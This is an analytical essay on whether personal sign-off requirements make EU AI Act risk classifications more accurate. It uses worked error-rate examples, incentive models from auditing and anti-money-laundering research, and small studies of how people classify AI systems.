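# Does Personal Sign-Off Make AI Risk Classifications More Accurate?

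## What is being signed, and what counts as an accurate classification

Risk classification assigns an AI system to a legal or organisational risk level, which determines the duties that apply. The purpose is to avoid requiring the same paperwork for a spam filter as for software that helps decide who gets a loan. Usually the organisation that builds or uses the system classifies it. A personal sign-off requirement means that a named individual must also confirm, by signature or recorded approval, that the chosen level is correct. Whether this makes classifications more accurate depends on what exactly the person signs and how accuracy is defined.

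A hypothetical company sells recruiters a tool that ranks job applicants by comparing their CVs with a job description. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, classify such a tool as high-risk even if recruiters may override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. Makers of such tools must meet all the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists among these requirements a continuous risk-management process, controls on training and test data, technical documentation, and automatic logs kept for at least six months. *Article 16* of the Act also requires a conformity mark, registration, corrective action, and proof of compliance when an authority makes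 a reasoned request.

A slightly different product might only write job descriptions, using tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already drawn up. Under the Commission's draft, this is a narrow procedural task, so the tool is exempt from the high-risk duties. Its maker only has to write an assessment and register the tool in an EU database. If the tool picks the necessary qualifications itself, it is high-risk again, and the company has many more duties.

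The company first decides which side of this line its product falls on. The European Commission says the provider (broadly, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market) is responsible for the assessment, under the supervision of national authorities. Those authorities can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that chose the lower level to escape the rules.

### The parts of a sign-off requirement

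Whoever signs the ranking tool's classification vouches for what the tool does, who will use it, and how the sales material describes it, and also for a legal conclusion drawn from those facts. A product manager may be sure of the facts but have no idea about the law, and the reverse may be true of the company's lawyer.

Someone must also decide what counts as part of the system. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies with the AI Act, describes a hiring platform with four AI modules. The CV screener and the video-interview analyser are high-risk, an assistant that drafts interview notes is subject only to transparency duties, and a dashboard summarising candidates' feedback is low-risk. The Commission's draft would treat modules as one system if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. A signer who classifies the note-drafting assistant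 correctly on its own could therefore still misclassify the platform.

A requirement to sign can combine up to five things, and a lawmaker could adopt any one of them without the others.

The simplest element of sign-off is being identifiable. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness framework for organisations outside the Union, recommends a named business owner for each material AI system. An outsider then knows whom to ask, but the owner need not have examined or asserted anything. Another element is a statement of what a person knows, such as "I have read the design documents and know of no customer who uses this tool to rank people." An employee could make that statement in an anonymous internal survey and face no penalty if it proved false. Personal liability requires neither a public name nor a statement, since a statute could fine the head of product for a wrong risk level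 even if she signed nothing and never saw the file. A rule on professional competence could restrict classification work to people with a particular qualification without requiring them to sign their reports.

The remaining duty is to record the reasons for a classification. EU law already requires this without mentioning any individual, so a company can comply without a signature. The European Commission's published text of *Article 6* requires a provider that considers a listed system not to be high-risk to document its assessment before putting the system on the market. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the document should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls within a listed use, which exemption applies, and why the system does not profile people.

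Existing templates and frameworks combine these parts differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a risk-assessment form that an officer and an engineering owner sign and date after filling every row with evidence. Microsoft's framework for its most capable models, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives the final deployment decision to certain executive officers "or their delegates". They approve by virtue of their position, with written reasons on file but no stated test of their expertise. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models divides responsibility further. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, so the person who owns a risk need not be the person who checks how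 the company handles it.

The differences matter when interpreting evidence. Suppose the hiring-tool company introduces a form that requires written reasons and a signature, and its classifications become more accurate. The written reasons alone may have caused the improvement. A study that introduces both requirements at once cannot separate their effects, and a lawmaker who adopted only the signature might not improve accuracy at all.

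### Counting the two kinds of error

Most risk schemes have several levels, but the boundary that matters most is usually the one between "high-risk" and everything else. A two-by-two table is enough to describe mistakes at that boundary. Each letter in the table stands for a number of systems.

| | Correct level: high-risk | Correct level: not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned level: high-risk** | *a*: correct | *b*: overclassification (false alarm) |
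| **Assigned level: not high-risk** | *c*: underclassification (miss) | *d*: correct |

The miss rate is *c* / (*a* + *c*), the share of truly high-risk systems classified too low. The false-alarm rate is *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of other systems classified too high. Overall accuracy is (*a* + *d*) divided by the total.

Overall accuracy, the figure people look at first, is a poor guide when high-risk systems are scarce. They do seem to be scarce, since most AI systems pose limited risk or none, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 systems are truly high-risk, and there are three ways of classifying them.

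| Practice | Misses | False alarms | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call nothing high-risk | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Ordinary review | 20 | 90 | 20% | 10% | 89% |
| Very cautious signer | 5 | 270 | 5% | 30% | 72.5% |

The company that never examines its systems gets the best accuracy score but finds none of the high-risk ones. Its score is high only because nine in ten systems were not high-risk under the law.

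Compared with ordinary review, the very cautious signer catches 15 more high-risk systems and wrongly burdens 180 more ordinary ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each error is. If a miss does *r* times as much damage as a false alarm, the signer's errors do less total damage only when *r* exceeds 180/15, or 12. Someone who thinks mostly of rejected applicants may believe a miss is more than 12 times as bad, while a small software firm that has to pay for the documentation may disagree. The extra false alarms also make the high-risk label less informative to the regulator. Under ordinary review, 80 of the 170 systems with the label deserve it (about 47%), compared with 95 of 365 (26%) under the cautious signer.

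Results therefore need to be broken down by class. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tests an AI classifier on generated scenarios and reports a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.82 for the high-risk class. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so the classifier missed 12% of the high-risk scenarios. Precision is the share of high-risk labels that were right, so 18% were wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly lower-risk scenarios that were labelled high-risk, and it can be far smaller than 18% when there are many lower-risk scenarios.

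### What makes a classification correct

The table's columns depend on someone knowing the correct level. That is a fairly safe assumption for the ranking tool, but other systems are borderline cases of vague terms, and authorities on the Act do not all interpret it the same way. Under the Commission's draft, a listed system escapes the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions and does no profiling, with no separate inquiry into how much risk it poses. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) treats the conditions as indications and the exemption as a concrete risk assessment, in which a low probability of harm can count in the provider's favour.

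On Gasiola and colleagues' reading, the classification depends heavily on how the harm is described. Suppose a screening tool has a one in ten thousand chance of unfairly excluding any one applicant and handles 50,000 applications a year. The probability is tiny for each application, but the probability of at least one unfair exclusion during the year is above 99% if the cases are independent. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing whichever interpretation suits the provider "risk hacking", and warn that it could lead to underclassification.

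A court ruling is the strongest basis for judging whether a classification is accurate, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding, even in final form, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But courts rule on few cases, and their rulings come late. The cases that authorities pursue will not be a random sample either. Authorities' power to fine covers systems that a provider wrongly placed *below* high-risk, so enforcement records would probably show many such errors and hardly any overclassification, even if overclassification were common.

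Even a court judgment may not be final. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, trained models to predict fair-trial rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, where a seven-judge Chamber decides most cases and a 17-judge Grand Chamber can later decide otherwise. They scored the models on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Models that learned from Chamber rulings scored about 14 on Chamber rulings and about −5 on Grand Chamber rulings. Models that learned only from Grand Chamber rulings scored about 0 and 19, respectively. The Grand Chamber test had just 34 cases and scores varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, which kind of model scored higher depended on which chamber's rulings were treated as correct.

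Where no ruling exists, a panel of experts can supply the correct answers, but those answers depend on how the votes are counted. Suppose three of five lawyers think a system is high-risk. Under majority rule, it is high-risk. If a single vote for the lower level is enough, it is not. If the panel keeps only unanimous cases, the system is left out of the test. Requiring unanimity gives clear answers but removes the hard cases, where a signer's extra care might have made a difference.

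A weaker standard is agreement between independent raters. The usual measure is kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act into three categories and reached a kappa of 0.69, with values for individual pairs and categories between 0.46 and 0.83. They were sorting legal requirements, not AI systems, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would agree on risk levels. Sign-off could also increase agreement while making classifications less accurate, for example if it frightened every rater into choosing "high-risk".

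Some disagreements may have no single right answer. Legal philosophers have long argued over whether hard cases have one, and people who build datasets meet the same problem. *Validate Your Authority* (2026), a benchmark on how courts treat earlier decisions, acknowledges that some answers it marks incorrect might be "not wrong" to a lawyer. One response in risk classification is to offer a third option, as *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* does with its category for uncertain systems that need specialist review. A fair test of sign-off would record such referrals separately instead of forcing them into one of the four cells.

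Whichever standard one picks, it measures whether the classification is legally correct, not whether the system later hurts anyone. The Commission's draft accepts that an exempt system may keep "certain risks", and it warns that job descriptions drafted from biased past data can disadvantage some groups of applicants. The job-description tool could therefore be correctly classified as exempt and still do harm. A ranking tool may belong in the high-risk class even if it harms no one for years, and the duties that come with that class may be the reason for its clean record. Counting incidents is a useful check on the rules, but it cannot show whether the signer applied them properly.

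### The rival claims

Supporters of personal sign-off argue that a lower risk level saves the company money, that the people who choose the level often want the product to ship, and that in a large organisation nobody in particular has to defend the choice. They say a named signer has a reason to read the file, ask the engineers what customers do with the tool, and reject a convenient reading of the exemption. If they are right, the miss rate should fall with little or no rise in false alarms. Some false alarms may even disappear, because a careful reader also notices when an exemption plainly applies.

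Critics make two predictions. The first is defensive overclassification, where signers choose a higher risk level than the evidence supports in order to protect themselves. The signer may answer personally for a miss, while the employer pays for a false alarm. Misses would then fall and false alarms would rise, as in the last row of the invented figures. The second is rubber-stamping, where the executive signs without any check that could have changed the classification. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, conclude from work with 78 practitioners at one large company that classification requires a combination of legal, technical and domain knowledge. An executive who lacks part of that knowledge can do little except trust the people who prepared the form. Rubber-stamping would make the paperwork look better without changing either error rate.

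These outcomes can coexist in one company. A signer might study the famous product, mark anything unfamiliar as high-risk and approve the rest with little scrutiny. No known study has compared the error rates of AI risk classifications with and without a personal signature. Even a good study would not settle the whole dispute, because some supporters would accept many false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, and they disagree with the critics about the value of *r*.

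## What incentive models predict

Supporters and critics of sign-off both make claims about how people behave when a wrong label could cost them money or damage their reputation. Formal models can show what would have to be true for each side to be right, but they can't settle which side is. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, is a good starting point because it separates how cautious people are from how well they can tell two kinds of case apart.

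### Where a signer draws the line

Suppose the signer at the hiring-software company reads a file and sums up its contents in one score, with higher scores meaning stronger evidence that the system is high-risk. Files can be misleading, so the scores vary. Scores for ordinary systems follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for truly high-risk systems follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation but a mean of d′, which measures discriminability, or how well the scores separate the two groups. At d′ = 1.5, the average high-risk system scores above 93% of ordinary ones, and at d′ = 2.5 it scores above 99%.

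The signer calls a system high-risk when its score exceeds a threshold, x*. The best threshold, as Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain, depends on how common the targets are and what each outcome is worth. Ignoring a taste for or against gambling, she should choose "high" when

Incentive models predict that the person signing off will classify a system as high-risk when (probability that the system is high-risk) × (her loss from a miss) > (probability that it is not) × (her loss from a false alarm).

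"Cost" here means how much worse off the wrong label leaves her than the right label would have. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is high-risk equal the odds before she opened the file, multiplied by how much likelier her score is among high-risk systems than among ordinary ones. For these two curves that likelihood ratio is exp(d′x − d′²/2). She should therefore choose "high" when the ratio exceeds

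β = (odds that a system is not high-risk) × (her cost of a false alarm ÷ her cost of a miss).

Taking logarithms gives the threshold:

x* = ln(β)/d′ + d′/2.

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives the same rule without the last term, because it measures the threshold from the midpoint between the curves.

Take 1,000 systems, this time with 200 truly high-risk, so that the odds against are 4 to 1.

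| Signer | d′ | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | x* | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 1.5 | 1 | 1.67 | 114 | 38 | 85% |
| Afraid of misses | 1.5 | 8 | 0.29 | 23 | 309 | 67% |
| Equal costs, more careful work | 2.5 | 1 | 1.80 | 49 | 28 | 92% |
| Afraid of misses, more careful work | 2.5 | 8 | 0.97 | 13 | 132 | 86% |

In the top row β is 4, so x* is 1.386/1.5 + 0.75, or about 1.67. About 4.7% of the 800 ordinary systems score above x*, and 56.9% of the 200 high-risk systems score below it. The signer dislikes both errors equally, but she misses more than half of the high-risk systems because they are the minority and she wants to be at least 50% sure before she calls a system high-risk.

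Penalizing a miss eight times as heavily lowers that threshold to one in nine, or about 11%. Misses fall by four fifths and false alarms rise eightfold, though the signer knows no more about any system. More careful work reduces both errors. A signer with d′ = 1.5 who got down to 49 misses only by lowering her threshold would raise about 168 false alarms, compared with 28 for the signer who works more carefully. Liability alone can move the threshold, but it raises d′ only if it leads someone to gather better information or put more effort into reading it.

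The frightened signer may be right. She makes 91 fewer misses and 271 more false alarms than the equal-cost signer, so her errors do less total damage if the public's ratio *r* is above about 3. If a miss really is eight times as harmful as a false alarm, her threshold is exactly right and the equal-cost signer's is too lax. Her overclassification is defensive only to the extent that her private ratio exceeds the public one.

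There is some evidence that thresholds can shift without a change in discriminability. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, the share of fakes affected people's thresholds but had no detectable effect on d′. Payoffs seem to move thresholds less than the formula predicts. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which naming a high tone correctly paid four times as much as naming a low one. The ideal threshold was about 0.4 below the midpoint. Participants without mood or anxiety symptoms averaged 0.13 below the midpoint, a third of the way to the ideal, and participants with symptoms averaged 0.05 above the midpoint. If the frightened signer likewise moved only a third of the way from 1.67 to 0.29, she would produce about 77 misses and 90 false alarms. Judging tones is very different from judging legal files, but the table's second row is probably an upper limit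 on the effect of an eightfold penalty.

### When the high-risk label is the expensive one

The frightened signer worries mainly about misses. Many signers would worry more about what the high-risk label costs the company. Suppose a signer loses one unit of bonus and goodwill whenever she applies a high-risk label, deserved or not, and eight units if an authority discovers a miss. Let *q* be the chance of discovery. A miss then carries an expected penalty of 8*q*, but it saves her the one unit she would have lost by applying the correct label. Her net expected loss from a miss is therefore 8*q* − 1, while her loss from a false alarm is still 1.

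With *q* at 25%, a miss and a false alarm leave her equally worse off, and she behaves like the signer in the table's top row. At 15%, a miss leaves her only 0.2 worse off, so β rises to 20 and the threshold to 2.75. She misses 179 of the 200 high-risk systems and raises 2 false alarms. At 12.5% or below, she gains nothing by choosing "high", however strong the evidence in the file, and misses all 200. Her overall accuracy is still 80%, only five points lower than where she started.

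An eightfold penalty can therefore produce heavy overclassification or none, depending on the chance of discovery and on who bears the cost of the label. Critics who predict defensive labelling assume that the signer does not share the employer's costs. In the extreme case, where the label costs her nothing and there is any chance of discovery, her best choice is to mark every system high-risk. Supporters who say companies now classify too low assume that everyone who chooses the level shares those costs. Sign-off could then correct that bias, but only if discovery is likely enough for the penalty to outweigh the bonus.

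### When it pays to sign unread

The model so far assumes that the signer reads every file. In a large company, she more often receives a completed form with a proposed risk level. Suppose a form is marked "not high-risk" and such forms are wrong 5% of the time. Reading the file behind the form takes €1,000 worth of her time, catches four in five of the errors and never raises a false alarm. A high-risk label costs her €10,000 whether or not it is correct. Let *E* be her expected penalty for a miss, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. She has three options.

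| What she does | Her expected cost per form |
|---|---|
| Signs "not high-risk" unread | 0.05*E* |
| Marks it "high-risk" unread | €10,000 |
| Reads, and corrects any error she finds | €1,400 + 0.01*E* |

The €1,400 covers her time and a 4% chance of having to apply the €10,000 label. The 0.01*E* is the expected cost of errors she misses. Reading before signing costs less than signing unread once *E* exceeds €35,000. For that to happen, the penalty must be above €140,000 if authorities discover one in four missed errors, or above €700,000 if they discover one in twenty.

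In general, signing the proposed low level unread is cheaper than reading whenever

cost of reading > (share of forms that are wrong) × (share of those errors that reading would catch) × (*E* − her cost of a high-risk label).

Rubber-stamping can thus be the signer's best choice if she is busy, if her staff are nearly always right, if errors are rarely discovered, or if she lacks the expertise to spot them. If *E* is below the cost of the label, she would not read the file even if reading took no time, because nothing in it could change what she signs. Signing without reading does little harm when the staff are nearly always right. In the other cases, it hides errors that a reader with time, knowledge and a reason to look would have caught.

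Larger penalties do not always lead to more reading. Once *E* passes €860,000, the expected penalty for errors she would miss even after reading is so large that she does better to mark everything high-risk without reading the file. If reading cost more than €7,600 instead of €1,000, no penalty would make her read. As the penalty rose, she would switch at *E* = €200,000 from signing "not high-risk" without reading to signing "high-risk" without reading.

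The upper limit exists because she can read carefully and still be punished for an error. If the law excused signers who had read carefully, reading would cost her a flat €1,400, which is always less than €10,000, and she would have no reason to label defensively. But this defence works only if a court can tell afterwards whether she read the file. If the court sees only a checklist, she will fill it in without reading the file.

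### Fines that produce too many warnings

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, derived a similar pattern for banks that must report suspected money laundering. In his model, a transfer is laundering with probability α, which is below one half. The bank can pay *m* to monitor the transfer and receive a signal, either "suspicious" or "clean", that is right with probability δ. It can then file a report at cost *c*. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not what signal it received, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it prosecutes a transfer the bank did not report, but not for reporting an innocent one.

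What the bank does depends on the size of the fine.

| Fine | What the bank does | What a report tells the government |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not monitor | Nothing, since the bank files none |
| Between two limits, F* and F** | Monitors and reports only suspicious transfers | That the bank saw a suspicious signal |
| Above F** | Monitors and reports everything | Nothing, since every transfer has one |

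Just below F* there is a band of fines for which the model gives no stable prediction, at least if neither side randomises.

The lower limit F* is the fine at which monitoring becomes worthwhile. The upper limit F** is the fine at which even a clean signal no longer reassures the bank. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.8, the chance of laundering is 50% after a suspicious signal and about 6% after a clean one, and a large enough fine makes even a 6% chance too risky for the bank. If monitoring costs as much as reporting, F** is about twice F*, so a government has limited room for error in setting the fine.

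For any fine to work, monitoring must be cheap enough relative to reporting:

*m* ≤ *c*(1 − α)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

In the same example, *m* can be at most 2.4 times *c*, or 0.4 times *c* if the signal is right only 60% of the time. Poor information makes it harder to find a fine that leads to honest reporting, and if the signal is poor enough, no fine can. In the model, excessive fines leave society worse off than no fines, because the government prosecutes no more laundering than if the bank had never monitored, and the bank has also paid for useless monitoring and paperwork.

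Takáts's main remedy is to lower fines and charge the bank a fee for every report, so that a false alarm costs it money. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole without weakening the incentive. He also finds that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder and each euro of fine will put more pressure on the bank to report.

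The "crying wolf" result assumes that the bank is penalized only for misses, that it can never be certain, that it cannot convey how suspicious it is, and that nobody can reconstruct its signal later. The result weakens if any of these assumptions is relaxed. For example, a risk classification form with written reasons conveys much more than a bare yes or no. The high-risk label is also useful apart from what it tells an investigator, because the duties it triggers apply to each system even when the regulator has too many to examine. Takáts considered American reporting and prosecution counts consistent with his model, while *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections of Italian banks increased reporting, and not only of low-quality reports.

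In Takáts's model, the bank pays both the fine and the cost of reporting. A high-risk label costs a company far more than a report costs a bank, so his reasoning suggests that a company liable for its own classifications has little reason to overclassify. Under a personal penalty, the signer pays for failing to label a high-risk system, while the company still bears the cost of the label. This lowers the signer's F** and makes overclassification more likely than if the company alone were liable.

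### Naming the auditor

Carcello and Santore (2015), in *Engagement Partner Identification*, model this gap between the individual and the employer for auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's accounts. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, decides how many resources to spend on it and whether to report aggressively, which roughly means accepting accounts that flatter the client. In the model, the partner makes the choices that suit the audit firm as long as the partner's reputation is safe. Printing the partner's name in the report puts that reputation at risk, so the partner's interests no longer match the firm's.

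Carcello and Santore's model predicts that named partners gather more evidence, which should make their reports more accurate, and that they may also report more conservatively than the firm would like. It predicts larger effects in large firms than in small ones. In the model, partners and firms will probably be worse off, while society may or may not gain overall.

In the threshold model, extra evidence raises d′ and conservatism lowers x*. A signer who made both changes would move from the table's top row to its bottom row, where misses fall from 114 to 13 and false alarms rise from 38 to 132. Overall accuracy would rise only from 85% to 86%, and it would fall if the gain in d′ were smaller. Carcello and Santore's prediction of better accuracy therefore carries over to AI only if the named signer can obtain useful evidence and has the authority to spend money on it. An engagement partner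 has that authority because they control the audit budget, but an executive who receives a finished form may only be able to decide whether to sign it.

The predicted conservatism is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that a reputation suffers mainly from being too lenient. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, considered this problem when it decided to make audit partners' names public. In its Federal Register notice (2016), the board argued that being identifiable adds a reputation risk that should make auditors more accountable, "at least in some circumstances". But it acknowledged in a footnote that some partners might avoid challenging aggressive accounting in order to protect their names. The board expected outsiders to build databases of each partner's restated accounts and reports of weak controls, so a partner who raises a problem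 adds an entry to their own record. Someone who signs AI risk classifications could have a similar reason to keep quiet if colleagues remember which products they delayed.

### More than one signature

Putting one person's name on a decision also changes what everyone else gains by checking it. Basu and Shekhar (2017), in *What's in a Name?*, analyse this with a simple model of two workers in a firm, before turning to a fuller model of audit partners. Some workers are always careful, while others are careful only when they benefit from it. Customers cannot observe care, so they pay according to how likely they think their worker is to be the always-careful type. Careless work fails half the time.

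A worker who causes a failure bears all the blame if customers know who did the job, but shares it with an innocent colleague if they do not. Suppose careful work costs 0.06 of the top fee and each worker keeps 80% of the pay from her own job. When customers do not know who did the job, an opportunistic worker takes care only if they initially think she is at least 48% likely to be reliable. Naming the worker lowers that threshold to 30%.

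Basu and Shekhar then let a worker's successor learn whether the worker cut corners and report it, though reporting does her some harm. If workers aren't named, reporting can still benefit her, because removing the culprit clears her reputation. Naming them removes that benefit, since her reputation is never in danger, and in the simple model she never reports, however small the harm. This result assumes that reputation is her only reason to report, and Basu and Shekhar suggest ways to give her another, such as closer inspection by the regulator or a payment out of the culprit's penalty. *Audit partner identification and audit quality* (Lee and Levine, 2020) models the firm's choice of internal quality control. According to Basu and Shekhar, who describe an earlier version, naming the partner makes the partner more careful but gives the firm less reason to pay for strong internal checks.

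The hiring-software company could have the same problem. If only the head of product signs the classification, she has more reason to ask how customers use the job-description tool, but an engineer who already knows that the tool has begun to pick the qualifications itself has less reason to volunteer this.

Asking several people to sign creates a different problem. Suppose any signer could catch an error by reading the file, and each would lose an amount *L* in expectation if nobody read it. Suppose also that reading takes effort equivalent to a quarter of *L*. A lone signer would read the file, but with more signers, each hopes that another will do it, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If the signers are all alike and cannot see what the others do, each skips the file just often enough that the others do equally well by reading or skipping. For *n* signers, the probability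 that nobody reads is (effort of reading ÷ *L*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). That is about 6% with two signers, 12.5% with three and 18% with five, even though each faces the full penalty. If they split a single penalty equally, four or more signers will not read at all, because no one's share exceeds the effort of reading.

A company can avoid this guessing by telling one person to read the form and the others to rely on her, but their signatures then add nothing. Real readers also miss errors, so a second reader may still be useful. In the earlier example, the first reader leaves 1% of forms wrong, and an independent second reader would catch four in five of those. The second reader has an incentive to read only if her own expected penalty exceeds €135,000, nearly four times the penalty needed to make the first person read.

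## Tests of how accurately people classify AI systems

The incentive models don't estimate how often a proposed risk level is wrong or how many of those errors a careful reader would catch. An employee of the hiring-software company who marks its ranking tool "not high-risk" may have skimmed the file, or he may have read every page without knowing that the Act covers recruitment. With a less obvious product, competent lawyers might disagree. A signature gives someone a reason to read, so it addresses carelessness directly, but ignorance and unclear law only indirectly, if at all. No known study measures how many errors come from each cause, but several small studies give some idea.

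### Short cases with known answers

For *Tough Decisions?* (2023), Hanif, Constantino and colleagues asked 16 people to sort eight AI systems, each described in a sentence, into the four risk levels of a draft of the AI Act (minimal, limited, high and unacceptable). Seven participants had a legal background and nine a technical one. Each classified four systems unaided, then the other four using a decision tree of 20 questions on topics such as the system's purpose and field of use. The researchers scored accuracy only on four obvious cases that the draft Act covered, including a spam filter and a system for remotely identifying political protesters from biometric data.

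| Participants | Right unaided | Right with the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 11 of 14 (78.6%) |
| Technical background | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |
| All | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |

Hanif and colleagues report the percentages, and the counts can be worked out from their schedule of who saw which case. Participants gave only two more right answers with the tree than without it, one in each group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and so could practice, since everyone used the tree second. The two columns also cover partly different people. Two of the lawyers saw all four obvious cases with the tree and none without it, while a third saw all four without it. The unaided figure is also imprecise. If the 32 answers were independent, 21 right answers would be consistent with a true accuracy between about 48% and 80%.

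If the results are taken at face value, people misclassified a third of the easy cases, and lawyers with a checklist still got 3 of 14 wrong. Legal training may help, but the technical group would have matched the lawyers with two more correct answers.

It is hard to say how many of these errors came from haste. Participants had nothing at stake and spent an average of 96 seconds on each unaided case. One lawyer finished all four in 57 seconds. Someone facing a fine would presumably take longer and might do better. Hanif and colleagues report times for each person but accuracy only by group, so their results don't show whether slower participants made fewer mistakes.

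The other four cases, including social robots for children with autism and software that transcribes speech, had proved difficult for earlier writers. The researchers did not score accuracy on these cases, and they themselves listed two possible levels for the robots and the transcription software. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.23 when participants worked unaided, meaning they disagreed about 77% as often as people answering at random. With the tree it fell to 0.09, close to chance. Among the lawyers alone it fell from 0.20 to 0.12.

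The fall may be noise, since the sample was so small. On the obvious cases, agreement was higher with the tree (0.44, up from 0.32), which makes sense if a checklist helps people find a clear rule but gives them more vague questions to disagree about when no rule is clear. A signature could likewise make two lawyers read the Act more closely without bringing them to the same answer. Hanif and colleagues also worked from a draft that lawmakers later amended, and used much shorter files than companies prepare, so their error rates don't measure how accurately people classify companies' files under the present law.

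### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Schnitzer and colleagues used the final Act and studied 78 people who build or manage AI products. Eleven of them classified one of their own systems in a web tool while at least two researchers watched by screen share. The other 67 used the tool alone while it logged their clicks, then filled in a questionnaire.

The observed participants often stumbled over the Act's terms, including "AI system". "Safety component" was especially hard, and it can decide whether a system is high-risk. The EU's Machinery Regulation defines the same term differently, so an engineer who knows that law could apply the wrong definition without noticing. Several participants also misread the questions about prohibited practices. They considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong risk level. More care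 would not necessarily have helped, because they had misunderstood what was being asked.

Of the 67 unobserved participants, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the same one, which asks whether another EU product law covers the system and requires an outside body to assess it. The Act lists 20 such laws. Schnitzer and colleagues think most practitioners can't be expected to know what each relevant law covers and which products need the outside assessment. Participants also struggled with unfinished products and products with many uses. Even an expert in EU law couldn't classify such a product until somebody decided what it was for.

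The study measured behaviour and confidence. The researchers saw people choose wrong levels but did not publish a count, so the study gives no accuracy rate. Some of the 46 participants who reported no difficulty may still have been wrong, since an engineer using the wrong definition of "safety component" would have found the question easy. Ten of the observed participants answered a follow-up survey, and only half of them agreed that they felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone.

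### How many systems are unclear

An older survey suggests that the rules themselves often leave a system's risk class unclear. In March 2023, appliedAI used the EU institutions' draft texts to classify 106 AI systems for ordinary company functions such as marketing, accounting and human resources. It classified 19 as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%) and 42 as unclear (40%), and thought one might be prohibited. Uncertainty varied by function. Nine of the ten human-resources systems were high-risk, while seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear.

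These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The final Act differs from the drafts, the systems came from a public library of examples, and appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in European industry, made the judgements itself. The figures still show how much could depend on a signer's caution. At a company with this mix of systems, 58% would be classified as high-risk if signers always chose the higher level when in doubt, and 18% if they always chose the lower level.

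appliedAI assumed that companies would choose the higher level when in doubt, but gathered from its discussions with EU institutions that most of the unclear systems could belong in the lower one. If both were true, companies would overclassify more than a fifth of all the systems in the survey, even with nobody signing anything. The first half of that is an assumption about companies, though, and appliedAI did not observe any of them choosing.

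*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that reads a product's documentation and proposes a risk level. Five AI ethics researchers classified two open-source systems themselves. All five called the first system, which ranks job applicants, high-risk. The second system outlines organs in medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three researchers called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell.

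The team chose the medical system because the fact that decides its level is disputable. The split therefore shows that informed readers can disagree, but not how often they do. The experts were not lawyers, and seeing the tool's output before answering may have made their answers more similar.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also found that the documentation lacked most of the facts their classification rules can use. Of 44 such facts, the files supplied six for the hiring tool and five for the medical one. Many of the missing facts may not have mattered for these products, but two experts commented that the medical system's documentation did not support the rule that had decided its risk level. Even a better lawyer would have had to ask the people who built the system to fill that gap, and a signer with something at stake might do that.

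### What the Commission's draft guidelines clarify

Participants in the Schnitzer study opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other help, and the researchers recommended an official catalogue of classified systems. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines that come close to this, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm commentary, describes the Commission's reading in enough detail to compare it with the points that had confused people.

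| Point of confusion | Reading in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| What is a "safety component"? | A system meant to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure could endanger people or property. Software that makes a gas appliance more efficient may qualify if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. |
| Does possible misuse count? | The intended purpose decides, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A clause in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses is not enough. |
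| Which infrastructure is "critical"? | Infrastructure covered by the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Systems that only inform, support or optimise its operation fall outside. |
| Who counts as a worker? | Employees, and also, for example, platform workers and self-employed people formally integrated into an organisation. |
| When is a use "law enforcement"? | The task decides, whatever the official status of the body using the system. |

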